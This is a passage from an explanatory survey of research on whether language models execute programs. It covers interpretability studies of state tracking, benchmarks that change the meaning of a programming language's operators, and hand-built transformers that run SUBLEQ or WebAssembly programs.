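Another way is to combine the swaps in pairs before looking at any values. The first two swaps together have the effect of `x, y, z = y, z, x`, and so do the last two, because they are the same pair again. Doing this twice amounts to `x, y, z = z, x, y`, which turns 1, 2, 3 into 3, 1, 2. This method gives the right answer without computing any of the three intermediate orders in the table.

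This works because updates are associative, meaning they can be grouped in any way as long as their order stays the same. The third and fourth swaps, for example, combine into a single update that can be computed before the values it acts on are known. Reversing the order of the first two swaps, however, would give the wrong combined update, `x, y, z = z, x, y`.

Li and colleagues write the tree version, which they call the associative algorithm, as a rule for hidden states. With h(t, l) for what the token at position t holds after l rounds of combining, it is

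```
h(t, l) = h(t − 2^(l−1), l−1) · h(t, l−1)
```

where the dot means doing the left update first. Each token starts with its own update. After one round it covers two updates, after two rounds four, and after seven rounds 128, which is enough for the whole sequence of 100. Stepping through the sequence one update per layer would take about 100 layers. The main model in the study, Pythia-160M, has twelve.

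### Telling the algorithms apart

Both methods give the correct order every time, so Li and colleagues had to look inside the model. They ran it on two sequences that differ only in the first update. During the second run, they replaced the hidden states of the first few tokens at one layer with those from the first run, and checked whether the first run's answer came back. The table shows how many tokens' hidden states must be replaced to recover that answer for a sequence of eight updates.

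| Layers of combining so far | Step by step | In a tree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 8 |

In the tree, the first update has spread to the second token after one round, where the final answer draws on it. After two rounds, the answer draws on the fourth token. The trained models showed this doubling, and the accuracy of probes for the current order also rose roughly exponentially with depth. Li and colleagues found no sign of step-by-step tracking in any model, nor of a method that handles all the updates at once in a fixed number of layers, although such a method exists for three objects.

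Some of the models first used a shortcut that correctly rules out half of the possible orders. Any given reordering can be made from swaps, and the number of swaps needed is either always even or always odd, a property called parity. To find the parity of the whole sequence, a model only has to check whether the number of odd updates is even, which takes a few layers whatever the length. The four swaps above have even parity, which leaves three of the six possible orders: 1, 2, 3; 2, 3, 1; and 3, 1, 2. These models then used a tree to work out which of the remaining orders was correct. Li and colleagues call this combination the parity-associative algorithm.

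Interventions distinguish the two kinds of model quite clearly. A parity-type model passes the parity to its last token in the early layers, so if the first update is changed to one with a different parity, restoring the representations of a few earlier tokens at a later layer recovers the rest of the answer but leaves the parity wrong. Probing results are consistent with this. After about two layers, probes on these models give the correct order of three objects a probability of around one third, as expected if only the parity is known. In models without the parity shortcut, probes could read the parity only at the last layer, if at all.

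Li and colleagues also found attention heads in the parity-type models that attend mainly to odd updates. The clearest one did so at 90% of sequence lengths, compared with 3% for the strongest candidate in a model that used only the tree.

The parity-type models first learned the parity over the full 100 updates and only later the exact order, whereas the other models learned both together. They were also less reliable than the other models on long sequences, where they began to get the order wrong while still getting the parity right.

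Models that differ only in the order of their training examples sometimes learn different algorithms. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pretrained Pythia models tended to learn the plain tree algorithm, while Pythia models trained from random parameters tended to learn the parity-associative algorithm. When Li and colleagues trained a model to predict parity alone before training it on the full task, it learned the parity-associative algorithm, even if it was a pretrained Pythia model that would otherwise have learned the plain tree.

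The paper describes these patterns as necessary but not sufficient signs of the algorithms. The attention patterns, for example, look like several overlapping trees with redundant branches. Every model in the study was also trained on this one task, with the correct order supplied after every update. It is still unknown whether a model uses the same method when it reads a program.

### Working backwards from the question

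Recent studies of pretrained models and small arithmetic models found a third method, in which the network keeps the early values at their original positions and does most of its computation when it reaches the question. Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, trained a two-layer transformer on sequences such as c=1, b=17, a=42, b+19=?, with addition modulo 59. The first layer labels each assigned number with the name of the variable before it. In the second layer, attention at the final token retrieves the numbers labelled with the names in the question, and the part of the layer after attention adds them. The same component adds numbers that appear directly in the question, and on its own it was right for 99.94% of all pairs. Here too, the model learned in phases, first adding plain numbers and later handling variables. The detailed analysis covers one training run.

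*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes a similar pair of heads for Python. After `current = set()` or `current = ""`, one head copies the variable's name to the value's position, and a later head uses the name to look up whether `current` is a set or a string. The heads retrieve a type rather than a changing value, but the lookup method is the same.

Lookup alone doesn't handle swaps. Oh and Demberg (2026), in *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking*, gave Gemma and Llama models short texts in which Box R contains a rabbit and Box S a sock, and the boxes then swap their items. When asked about Box R, the models seemed to look up Box S instead and retrieve the sock from the sentence that first mentioned it, rather than update the contents of the boxes after the swap. In the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, 38 of 672 attention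 heads were enough for 89% accuracy, compared with 100% for the full model and 34% for random sets of 38 heads.

The same method, working backward from the final `x`, works on the program with four swaps. The fourth swap doesn't change `x`. The third gives `x` the old value of `y`, the second gives `y` the old value of `z`, and the first doesn't change `z`, so the answer is the original `z`, which is 3. This method follows every update but needs no program state after the first line.

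Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, studied texts in which objects are put into boxes, moved and removed, mainly using the code model CodeLlama-13B. At the last token before the answer, probes could identify the contents of the box in question with nearly 90% accuracy, but their accuracy on the locations of all the mentioned objects was below 30%. The model seemed to collect the relevant operations in parallel, and the states of the box after each operation did not appear one after another through the layers.

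For removals, the model used a cruder method than tracking. Reading "remove the hat from Box 0" attaches a kind of tag to the hat that makes the model less likely to mention it later, whichever box the question is about. This is harmless in the original test, because each object occurs only once. Tang and colleagues predicted that the method would fail if the hat was in Box 3 all along, so that the instruction to remove it from Box 0 had no effect. In such cases, CodeLlama-13B wrongly omitted the hat from Box 3's contents 84% of the time, and Llama 3.1 70B did so 49% of the time. Erasing the tag at one layer restored the hat in about two thirds of CodeLlama's failures. This use of an intervention is convincing because it led to a new prediction about behaviour that proved correct.

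Pretrained models can also pass information from line to line, at least with some help. In *Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, Jin, Deng and Wang (2026) tested chains such as `K = apple`, `B = K`, `D = B`. (Zehao Jin is not the Jin of the Karel experiments.) Thirteen pretrained models followed only 1.4 to 3.6 lines reliably. The researchers then added a trainable adjustment of 65,537 parameters at one layer of Qwen3-8B, without changing the original weights. Training this adjustment on such chains raised the model's accuracy on 24-line chains from 15.5% to 99%.

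With the adjustment in place, the middle layers passed along a marker of which chain each line belongs to, and a late layer fetched the value from its original line. When Jin and colleagues blocked each line's attention to the line that defines its variable in layers 14 to 22, accuracy on two-chain programs dropped to chance. Blocking it in the next seven layers made almost no difference. The adjustment can't move information between tokens, so the original network must be doing that. But the result shows what the network can do after task-specific training. By default, it stops following a chain after a few lines.

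### Two senses of simulating a program

Saying that a model simulates a program can mean two things. In the strict sense, the network computes each program state from the previous one, in the order the program runs. In the loose sense, it works out the effect of the program's updates by any correct method, such as combining them in a tree or searching backwards from the question, and so gets the right state for any program of that kind. The models that Li and colleagues trained simulate in the loose sense, at least up to the lengths they can handle. The removal tag in CodeLlama is not simulation in either sense, because it does not depend on which box the instruction names.

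The model that Wu and colleagues trained computes the values of intermediate variables, but it resolves lines in order of how many assignments separate them from a digit. It resolves a line near the end such as `k = 4` before an earlier line that depends on three others.

Li and colleagues' models also compute every intermediate order, because their training required each one, but in a tree the final answer doesn't depend on all of them. With four updates, the last token combines the effect of the first two, held at the second token, with the effect of the last two, which it already holds. The order after the third update appears at the third token in the same round, too late to contribute. If researchers changed it there, the answer would stay the same, and they might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use program states. Changing the second token before that round would alter the answer.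 An intervention on a Karel model could mislead researchers in the same way.

In the loose sense, a model can follow a program by combining the effects of its steps without computing every intermediate value. A model that recognises a summing loop over `[3, 5, 6]` may also reach 14 without computing the intermediate total 8, but it does so by recognising the loop rather than combining the effects of its lines. If the loop instead runs `total = n - total`, starting from 0, Python's totals are 3, 2 and 4. The last two passes turn a total t into 6 − (5 − t), which is t + 1, so a network that combines these passes first goes from 3 to 4 without computing 2. A probe for the 2 would find nothing, even though the network would have used every line and reached the right answer.

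## What happens when the meaning of the language is changed

A network can follow a program by combining the program's updates in a tree or by searching backwards from the question, so the absence of an intermediate value from its hidden states doesn't prove that it guessed. Some researchers therefore change the language instead of examining the hidden states. They keep a program's text, give some of its symbols other meanings, state the new rules in the prompt and ask the model for the result. If the program gives different results under the new and usual rules, the model's answer can show which rules it followed.

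Meaning-preserving edits, by contrast, change the text but not the right answer. Jin and Rinard also gave their robot's operations new meanings, but only their probes learned those meanings. In the experiments below, the model itself has to use the new rules.

In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Zhaofeng Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) explain the logic of such tests. They write a task as a function f_w that maps an input x to an output y under conditions w. When the task is to run Python, x is a program and w covers Python's usual rules, such as the meaning of `+`. A model that has learned the general procedure f should do about as well when w changes, if it understands the change and the new version is no harder. A model that relies on patterns specific to the usual conditions should do worse.

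### Two early tests on Python

Wu and colleagues invented ThonPy, a language identical to Python except that it numbers list items from one instead of zero. In Python, `"qrstu"[4]` is "u", and in ThonPy it is "t". The researchers asked models for the results of 113 test cases based on HumanEval problems. With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4 got 73.5% right under Python's rules and 24.8% under ThonPy's.

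To check that the models had understood the change, the researchers also asked 750 much simpler questions, like the one about "qrstu". GPT-4 answered 99.7% of these correctly for Python and 90.9% for ThonPy, so it had mostly grasped the new rule. But a program with a loop may look up list items many times, and if each lookup independently had a 9.1% chance of going wrong, about eleven lookups would account for the whole drop in its score on full programs. GPT-3.5 and Claude got only 25.9% and 37.3% of the simple ThonPy questions right, so their low scores on full programs (10.6% and 6.2%) are mostly evidence that they hadn't understood the rule.

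The same study tested addition in other number bases. In base 9, the digits stop at 8, so 27 + 62 makes 100. GPT-4 added two-digit numbers correctly 98.2% of the time in base 10 and 38.6% of the time in base 9. After it saw sixteen worked examples, the figures were 99.9% and 88.4%. The examples closed most of the gap, but the rest shrank only slowly as the researchers added more. Without examples, GPT-4 also did better in bases 8 and 16, which programmers use, than in bases 9 and 11. This suggests that familiarity explains a large part of the effect.

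Miceli-Barone, Barez and colleagues (2023), in *The Larger They Are, the Harder They Fail*, used a change that Python itself allows:

```python
len, print = print, len
```

After the Python line `len, print = print, len`, `print(x)` returns the length of `x` and `len(x)` displays it. In one study, researchers took 1,000 functions from GitHub and put a line like this before each, swapping two built-in functions that the code uses. They then compared the probabilities a model gave to the original function body and to a version with the two names exchanged, which is the correct one after the swap. Every model preferred the original every time. In the OPT, GPT-3 and InstructGPT families, trained mainly on ordinary text, larger models tended to prefer the wrong version more strongly. The CodeGen models, trained on code, showed little change with size.

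This is good evidence that the models have a strong habit, but poor evidence about whether they understand the code. A language model's probabilities estimate what people would write next, and hardly anyone exchanges `len` and `print`. The wrong version was also the function's real body, which some models may have seen in training. Miceli-Barone and colleagues ran a fairer test by showing chat models both versions and asking which was correct. Guessing would give 50%, but Anthropic's Claude models scored 10% to 18%, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scored under 4%, so the models consistently chose the familiar version.

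### Swapped operators and unknown symbols

Both of these tests describe the change in a sentence or a line of code. PLSemanticsBench, by Thimmaiah and colleagues, instead gives models a formal semantics with a rule for every construct in C\*, a small C-like language with integer variables, `if` and `while` statements, and a few commands such as `break`. The benchmark provides the rules in two notations. A small-step semantics like Plotkin's has a separate rule for each simplification, while K semantics rewrites the program in larger steps and leaves much of the simplification implicit.

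The researchers changed the rules in two ways. The first swaps the meanings of six pairs of operators: `+` and `-`, `*` and `/`, `<` and `>`, `<=` and `>=`, `==` and `!=`, and `&&` ("and") and `||` ("or"). Other symbols and keywords keep their meanings. The second replaces all operators and keywords with letters from the rarely used Caucasian Albanian script, so that a model can learn what they do only from the rules.

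Leaving out some bookkeeping for loops, the small-step rule for adding two numbers looks like this before and after the swap:

```
     standard                 swapped

   v3 = v1 + v2             v3 = v1 − v2
 -------------------      -------------------
 ⟨v1 + v2, σ⟩ → v3        ⟨v1 + v2, σ⟩ → v3
```

Below the line, `+` is a symbol in the program. Above it, the signs stand for ordinary arithmetic. Suppose `x` is 5, `y` is 3, and the program contains the line `ans = (x + y);`. The two sets of rules give the same steps except for one:

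| Step | Standard rules | `+` means subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| Look up `x` | `5 + y` | `5 + y` |
| Look up `y` | `5 + 3` | `5 + 3` |
| Apply the rule for `+` | 8 | 2 |
| Assign the result | `ans` is 8 | `ans` is 2 |

An answer of 2 follows the rules, 8 comes from habit, and 15 would be some other kind of mistake.

In the main task, the model must give the program's final state. The prompt contains the rules and one worked example. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on 162 short programs. The researchers adapted these programs by hand from coding problems, replacing the variable names with random strings.

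| Model | K: standard | K: swapped | K: unknown symbols | Small-step: standard | Small-step: swapped | Small-step: unknown symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100 | 97 | 94 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99 | 79 | 94 | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 41 | 84 | 100 | 63 | 95 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 71 | 82 | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 93 | 21 | 72 | 95 | 3 | 77 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, with written reasoning | 77 | 8 | 56 | 69 | 3 | 33 |

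Every model in the table except Gemini 2.5 Pro lost more accuracy from the swap than from unknown symbols. Writing out the reasoning raised Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy from 29% to 77% under the standard K rules, but only from 4% to 8% under the swapped rules.

With the same swaps, QwQ 32B got 71% right when the rules were in K notation and 7% when they were in small-step notation. The standard small-step rule uses `+` for both the program's symbol and the arithmetic, so a model might treat the swapped version as a misprint, whereas K notation marks the arithmetic separately. That can't be the general explanation, though, because o3-mini did better with the small-step rules.

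Even Gemini was less accurate on longer programs. Thimmaiah and colleagues used a language model to translate contest solutions into C\* and a fuzzer, a tool that generates programs at random, to produce large, tangled programs. The table shows Gemini 2.5 Pro's results with the K rules.

| Programs | Median lines | Median steps in a run | Standard | Swapped | Unknown symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
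| Human-written | 19 | 20 | 100 | 97 | 94 |
| Translated | 106 | 180 | 94 | 85 | 91 |
| Fuzzer-generated | 794 | 190 | 69 | 26 | 49 |

A small, fixed risk of error at each step can't explain this pattern. On the short programs, which typically run for 20 steps, Gemini lost 3% of its correct answers after the swap. At that rate, it should lose about a quarter of them over 180 or 190 steps. The translated and fuzzer-generated programs both typically run for about that long, but Gemini lost about a tenth of its correct answers on the translated programs and more than 60% on the fuzzer-generated ones. The difference seems to come from the size and complexity of the code that the model has to search while keeping track of the swaps.

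The fuzzer-generated programs also help separate the effect of unknown symbols from that of swapped operators. Unknown symbols lowered Gemini's score by 20 points, which is roughly the effect of having to look up every operator and of a longer prompt, since the new symbols take up about twice as many tokens. Swapping familiar operators lowered the score by 43 points, although most of the program kept its usual meaning. With the small-step rules, the drops were closer, at 22 and 30 points.

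### Choosing rules and writing full traces

A wrong final state doesn't show where the execution went wrong. In a second task, models had to list, in order, the rules that a program uses. The researchers chose programs whose variables don't change until the last step, so the models hardly had to track state. With the K rules, the swap lowered scores from 64% to 47% for Qwen2.5 32B with written reasoning, from 93% to 65% for o3-mini, and from 92% to 83% for GPT-5-mini.

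Thimmaiah and colleagues take these drops as a sign that familiar meanings dominate even single decisions. But each drop is much smaller than the same model's drop on final states, and with the small-step rules most models lost fewer than ten points, if any. A model can often find the rule for `+` by matching the symbol, whatever that rule does with the numbers. The results are therefore consistent with a model that finds the right rule but still does ordinary addition. The two tasks use different programs, so the comparison is only suggestive.

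In the hardest task, the model must write out the whole execution trace, with every rule and every program state. Only four of the eleven models got any traces completely right on the short human-written programs. Gemini had the best score, 35%, with the small-step rules under both kinds of change. It got 32% under the standard rules, so the new meanings can't be why it found the task hard. Gemini also gave the correct final state for at least 98% of these programs under the same rules. Its trace score was low mainly because it is difficult to write a long formal record without an error. A model that got 95% of steps right would complete only about 36% of twenty-step traces.

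### Predicting whether a program fails

*Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (Lara Marinov and colleagues, 2026) requires much less of the model, which only has to decide whether a program runs successfully or stops with an error and, if it stops, which rule it breaks. Thimmaiah is a co-author, and the paper uses the same language and valid programs, so it isn't an independent replication. For each of 491 valid programs, the researchers made five invalid ones, one each with a `break` outside a loop, a `continue` outside a loop, a division by zero, a remainder after division by zero, and an undeclared variable. The six cases are equally common, so random answers score about 17%.

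The table gives the percentage of correct answers from the three strongest models on the human-written programs, with the K rules.

| Model | Standard | Swapped | Unknown symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Qwen 32B | 99 | 77 | 98 |
| Ministral 3 14B, with written reasoning | 99 | 79 | 91 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B, with written reasoning | 99 | 81 | 72 |

Across all models and both notations, the median drop was 19 points for swaps and 32 for unknown symbols, the opposite of the pattern in PLSemanticsBench. Two of these three models still lost more from swaps.

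The types of error tested probably explain much of the reversal, since most of the questions don't depend on the swap. The swap changes the symbol involved in only one of the five errors, division by zero, because `%`, `break` and `continue` keep their meanings. Marinov and colleagues also exchange the symbols in the program, so a division such as `3045 / 0` becomes `3045 * 0`, which looks harmless. A model that missed every such case and nothing else would lose 16.7 points, and the three strongest models lost between 18 and 27, counting both notations. The researchers report that accuracy on division by zero fell under the swap. Unknown symbols also hide `break` and `continue`, and accuracy on those two errors fell more than on the others.

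The answer in this simpler task was only one verdict and one rule number, yet models with near-perfect scores under the standard rules lost about a fifth of their accuracy when the rules changed. Producing long answers was therefore not the only problem in PLSemanticsBench. The models also did worse on longer programs. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B fell to 89% on fuzzer-generated code under the standard K rules and to 58% under the swapped ones.

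### From wrong answers to memorisation

These studies mostly draw the same conclusion. Marinov and colleagues write that models still rely heavily on patterns from their training, and Miceli-Barone and colleagues write that models use shallow correlations instead of understanding code. The argument assumes that the model understood the new rules, that they were no harder to follow than the usual ones, and that a model which executes ordinary programs could also execute programs under the new rules. If all three assumptions hold and the model still does much worse under the new rules, its success on ordinary programs must come from memorised associations.

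Thimmaiah and colleagues tested understanding with multiple-choice questions that asked models to match a rule to its English description, or the reverse. Most models answered almost all of them correctly, even under the swapped rules. This shows that they can interpret a rule when a question directs them to it. In the main tasks, nothing in the program signals the changed rule, because `x + y` looks the same as usual. The model has to recall each time that the usual meaning may not apply. QwQ 32B's scores of 71% and 7% also show that notation can matter far more than the multiple-choice results suggest.

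The assumption of equal difficulty is weaker. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an objective measure of difficulty may not exist, and that base 11 is arguably harder than base 10 because it has an extra digit. ThonPy is also more awkward than it sounds, because subtracting one from every number in square brackets to turn it back into Python would change dictionary keys as well as positions.

People would also struggle with these changes. Someone fluent in arithmetic who has to read `+` as minus for a whole page will sometimes add by mistake, but this doesn't mean they memorised sums instead of learning to add. Wu and colleagues expect people to do worse under time pressure, but not necessarily when they can check their work. That seems plausible, but they did not test people. A fair comparison would give people and models the same programs and the same chance to revise.

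If the models couldn't apply rules from a prompt, unknown symbols should hurt at least as much as swaps, because they leave nothing familiar to rely on. In PLSemanticsBench they mostly hurt much less. DeepSeek-Qwen 32B followed the rules in 77% of the short programs when they were written for letters it had hardly ever seen, but in only 3% when they contradicted the usual operators. It could look up and apply a rule, but the familiar meaning interfered.

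Training may be able to weaken this interference, which *Code over Words* (2026) calls semantic inertia. The paper trains a model to write Python code for the rules of a grid world, using pairs of examples with identical grids and contradictory rules, so the model can't produce the right code from the grid alone. This is a reasonable way to reduce a model's reliance on familiar meanings, though it would do little for a model that could not apply rules at all.

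The third assumption, that a model which executes ordinary programs could also follow new rules, is the weakest. An ordinary Python interpreter executes Python correctly but would fail the ThonPy test, because its rules are fixed and it can't read new ones from a prompt. Similarly, a network could have learned in training that `+` adds, and apply that rule line by line, without being able to replace it on request. "Memorisation" can therefore mean remembering what a kind of program usually returns, which conflicts with execution, or remembering what a symbol means, which does not.

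Better-chosen programs could tell these apart. Here is a variant of the summing program:

```python
nums = [3, 5, 6]
total = 0
for n in nums:
    total = n - total - 1
print(total)
```

Suppose the prompt says that `+` and `-` have exchanged meanings. There are then three answers to look for:

| What the model does | Totals after each pass | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises a summing loop and adds the list | none needed | 14 |
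| Executes the program with the usual meanings | 2, 2, 3 | 3 |
| Executes the program with the swapped meanings | 4, 10, 17 | 17 |

A model that answers 3 has ignored the new rules but handled the program's unusual update correctly. That would be evidence of execution, although the test would mark the answer wrong. Accuracy figures count 3 and 14 alike as wrong, so the large drops in these studies show that models often fail to follow new rules, but not whether the models were executing or recognising when they failed. Researchers could find out by checking how often a wrong final state is exactly the one the usual rules would produce, especially on fuzzer-generated programs, whose results a model is unlikely to have seen before.

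### What Gemini's score shows

Gemini 2.5 Pro got 97% of the short programs right under the swapped K rules and 98% under the small-step ones. A model that relied on the usual meanings could not do this, so not all language models fail to follow new rules. The failures of weaker models therefore don't show that training on text and code always produces mere recitation. Thimmaiah and colleagues treat Gemini as a rare exception among the models they tested.

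Gemini's score doesn't show how it handled the swap. It might apply the new rule each time it meets an operator, or it might first rewrite the program by swapping the operators in the six pairs and then run the result as ordinary C. The second method also takes the new meanings from the prompt, but it uses them only once and then relies on the model's usual skills, whether those are execution or recognition. Wu and colleagues worried about the same shortcut in some of their tasks, so they told models not to use it when drawing. On the long, tangled programs generated by a fuzzer, Gemini's score fell to 26% under the K rules and 39% under the small-step rules, so whichever method it used did not work well there.

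All the models in PLSemanticsBench date from 2025 or earlier. Marinov and colleagues tested open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and the newest of these, Ministral 3, came in versions of up to 14 billion. The scores are therefore weak evidence about the strongest systems of 2026. On short programs, a swap made the weakest models of 2025 fail almost completely but lowered the strongest models' scores by only about three points, so it would be unwise to treat the weaker models' failures as a fixed limit.

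Gemini 2.5 Pro is also a reasoning model, so it writes a long stretch of text before answering. It can write down the swapped meanings, apply them one line at a time and correct itself. Its score shows what a model can do over thousands of forward passes, each of which can use the text from earlier ones, whereas a single forward pass has a fixed number of layers and no such text to use.

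## Can a transformer execute a program exactly?

Theorists have studied how much it matters whether a model has one forward pass or thousands. Their results address three separate questions: whether any choice of weights makes a transformer execute programs without error, whether a transformer can do so in a single forward pass, and whether training ever arrives at such weights. A proof about one is little evidence about the others.

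### A computer laid out in the input

Giannou, Rajput and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, answered the question about weights by setting every weight of a small transformer by hand, without training, so that it runs programs. In their looped transformer, the network's output becomes its next input and the same layers run again. Each pass through the loop executes one instruction.

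The input is a matrix, with a column of numbers where a language model would have a token. The first part is a scratchpad that holds working values and the program counter, which is the address of the next instruction. Memory columns follow, each holding one whole number, and then instruction columns. Each memory and instruction column also contains its own address in binary, with −1 for 0 and +1 for 1.

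The machine has only one instruction, SUBLEQ, which takes three addresses a, b and c. It subtracts the number at a from the number at b and stores the result at b. If the result is zero or negative, the machine jumps to the instruction at c, and otherwise it goes on to the next one. Programs written this way are clumsy, but with unlimited memory they can express any computation.

Here is a small example with eight columns:

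| Column | Kind | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | scratchpad | program counter: 5 |
| 1 | memory | 0 |
| 2 | memory | −1 |
| 3 | memory | 3 |
| 4 | memory | 5 |
| 5 | instruction | (3, 4, 7) |
| 6 | instruction | (1, 1, 5) |
| 7 | instruction | (1, 2, 7) |

The program does the same as this Python code, with `x` in column 4:

```python
x = 5
while True:
    x = x - 3
    if x <= 0:
        break
```

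The instruction in column 6 subtracts a zero from itself, so the result is always zero and the machine always jumps back to column 5. The instruction in column 7 stops the program by repeatedly subtracting 0 from −1 and jumping to itself, which leaves the matrix unchanged.

### Two turns of the loop

| | First turn | Second turn |
|---|---|---|
| Program counter | 5 | 6 |
| Instruction fetched | (3, 4, 7) | (1, 1, 5) |
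| Numbers read | 3 and 5 | 0 and 0 |
| Subtraction | 5 − 3 = 2 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| Result written to | column 4 | column 1 |
| Zero or negative? | no | yes |
| New program counter | 6 | 5 |

Attention fetches the instruction. The program counter 5 is 101 in binary, which the scratchpad holds as (+1, −1, +1). An attention head takes the dot product of this vector with the address in each column. Column 5 has the same address and scores 3. Column 4, with address (+1, −1, −1), scores 1, and no wrong address scores higher. If the network multiplies the scores by 10 before softmax turns them into weights, each wrong column gets at most about two billionths of the weight that column 5 gets, so the head in effect copies column 5.

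The scratchpad matches its own counter just as well as column 5 does, so half the attention weight goes to the scratchpad. The head therefore returns the average of the instruction and the scratchpad's old contents. The feed-forward part of the layer, which works on each column separately, doubles this average and subtracts the old contents, leaving the instruction, (3, 4, 7).

In the next layer, two heads use the addresses 3 and 4 in the same way to fetch the numbers 3 and 5. Feed-forward calculations then subtract as ordinary processors do, by negating one number and adding. With four binary digits, 3 is 0011. Flipping the digits gives 1100, and adding one gives 1101, which represents −3. Adding this to 0101, which is 5, and dropping the last carry gives 0010, which is 2. Another attention layer writes this result into column 4 by matching the address in the other direction.

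The jump needs no attention. Let f be 1 if the result is zero or negative and 0 otherwise. For every binary digit of the address, the network computes

```
new = 2·ReLU(p − f) + 2·ReLU(q − (1 − f)) − 1
```

where p is the digit in the address of the following instruction, q is the digit in the jump address, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. In the first turn f is 0, so the part with q is zero whatever q is, and the formula returns p. In the second turn f is 1 and it returns q, which sends the program back to column 5. On the third turn the machine computes 2 − 3 = −1 and jumps to column 7.

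Softmax never gives the wrong columns a weight of exactly zero, so every read and write leaves a small error. A final layer rounds all values back to −1, 0 or 1, which works as long as the errors stay below one half.

### How big the machine is and what it assumes

Giannou and colleagues use nine layers with two attention heads. For n columns and numbers of N binary digits, the matrix has 8 log₂ n + 3N + 1 rows, which gives 37 rows for the example above. The number of layers doesn't depend on the program's length or running time, since a longer run only takes more passes through the loop.

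The proof assumes the network's arithmetic is exact, apart from softmax's small errors, and multiplies the attention scores by a factor that grows with the logarithm of n. Memory is limited to n columns, so any particular version of the machine has a fixed size.

The machine differs from a language model in more than its weights. Every column can attend to every other, including later ones, whereas a language model's tokens cannot attend to later ones. The machine also overwrites its memory and passes the whole matrix to the next iteration, while a language model can only append tokens to its text.

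Turkcan (2026), in *Loom*, made the design more practical, with 22 operations in eight layers. All the operations use the same subtraction circuit, and earlier layers only prepare its inputs. For example, the model copies a value by subtracting zero from it. The standard version has 4.7 million parameters and room for 928 instructions, and a Sudoku solver takes 284. A compiler translates a subset of C into these instructions. Numbers have only eight bits, so Turkcan could check the subtraction on all 65,536 possible pairs.

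*Looped ReLU MLPs May Be All You Need as Practical Programmable Computers* (2024) proves that a looped network of 23 feed-forward layers, without attention, can also run arbitrary programs. Being programmable in this sense therefore does little to distinguish transformers from other networks, and it can't explain why transformers do better with code.

### Compilers that write weights

Working out weights by hand is laborious, so researchers have built compilers for it. The best known start from RASP, a programming language that Weiss and colleagues published in 2021, whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. A `select` operation states which positions each position looks at, and `aggregate` averages the values found there. The running total from the summing program would look roughly like this:

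```
earlier = select(indices, indices, <=)
mean    = aggregate(earlier, tokens)
total   = mean * (indices + 1)
```

For the input 3, 5, 6, each position averages all numbers up to and including its own, which gives 3, 4 and about 4.67. Positions are numbered from 0, so the last line multiplies the averages by 1, 2 and 3 to get 3, 8 and 14. All three totals are computed in parallel, and computing the 14 does not require the 8.

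Tracr, a compiler that Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, translates RASP programs into transformer weights. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) explains that Tracr turns calculations on single positions into feed-forward weights and assigns each part of the program to a layer. Each variable gets its own directions in the hidden state so that variables don't interfere. The location of every variable is known, so these networks are useful for testing interpretability methods. If a probe or an intervention gives the wrong account of a compiled network, the error comes from the method.

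RASP programs have no loops of variable length, and the compiled network usually grows with the program. *ALTA*, a language and compiler from 2025, adds loops by compiling to Universal Transformers, which apply the same layer repeatedly. Its developers used it to build transformers that add numbers, and that determine whether a count is odd or even, for inputs of any length without writing down intermediate steps. *Learning Transformer Programs* instead trains a restricted transformer that software can then convert into a readable program. *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, still lists small programs and a narrow range of operations as significant limitations of the field.

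### An interpreter in the weights

A compiler can also translate an interpreter into weights, so that the network can run any program given in its input. In March 2026, the company Percepta announced that it had built a transformer whose weights implement an interpreter for WebAssembly, a low-level language to which C programs can be compiled (Tzamos, 2026, *Can LLMs Be Computers?*). The transformer has seven layers and a hidden state of only 36 numbers. Percepta has released code for compiling programs into transformer weights.

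Unlike Giannou and colleagues' machine, this one writes one token at a time from left to right. To compute 3 + 5, it receives instructions to put 3 and 5 on a stack, add them and output the result. It then writes a line for each instruction, with the value produced and the change in the height of the stack, and finally outputs 8. It can't erase anything, so it reconstructs the current program state by looking back. To read a variable, attention finds the line where the program last stored a value at that variable's address. To get the height of the stack, the network adds up all the changes so far by averaging and multiplying, as it does for the running total.

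Looking back through a long text is slow, because attention normally compares the current token with every earlier one. Tzamos avoids this by using heads that compare only two numbers per token. An entry stored at address j gets the pair (2j, −j²), and a request for address i gets (i, 1). (The post omits the minus sign, but the method needs it.) The score is then

```
2ij − j² = i² − (i − j)²
```

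which is highest when j equals i. For a request for address 3, the entries at addresses 2, 3 and 4 score 8, 9 and 8. The pairs are points in a plane, and finding the best match is a standard geometry problem that needs only logarithmic time in the number of entries.

The company Percepta reports generating more than 30,000 tokens per second on an ordinary processor and solving a famously hard Sudoku in under three minutes with a compiled solver. The speed relies on attention that picks only the best match instead of spreading weight with softmax, and Tzamos does not know whether exact softmax could be as fast.

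The network in Percepta's post contains an interpreter but no knowledge of language, although the post's title suggests a language model that can compute. If its claims hold up, Percepta has shown that a standard left-to-right transformer with fixed weights can run compiled programs for a very long time, though an ordinary computer would run them far faster.

### Circuits added to trained models

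Sah (2026), in *A CPU Inside an LLM*, added hand-made arithmetic circuits to two small open language models without any training. The main difficulty was that these models rescale each hidden state by a factor that varies more than 250-fold between tokens, so a 3 stored in one layer may not still be a 3 in the next. Sah stored a reference value beside each number. The model rescales both by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change.

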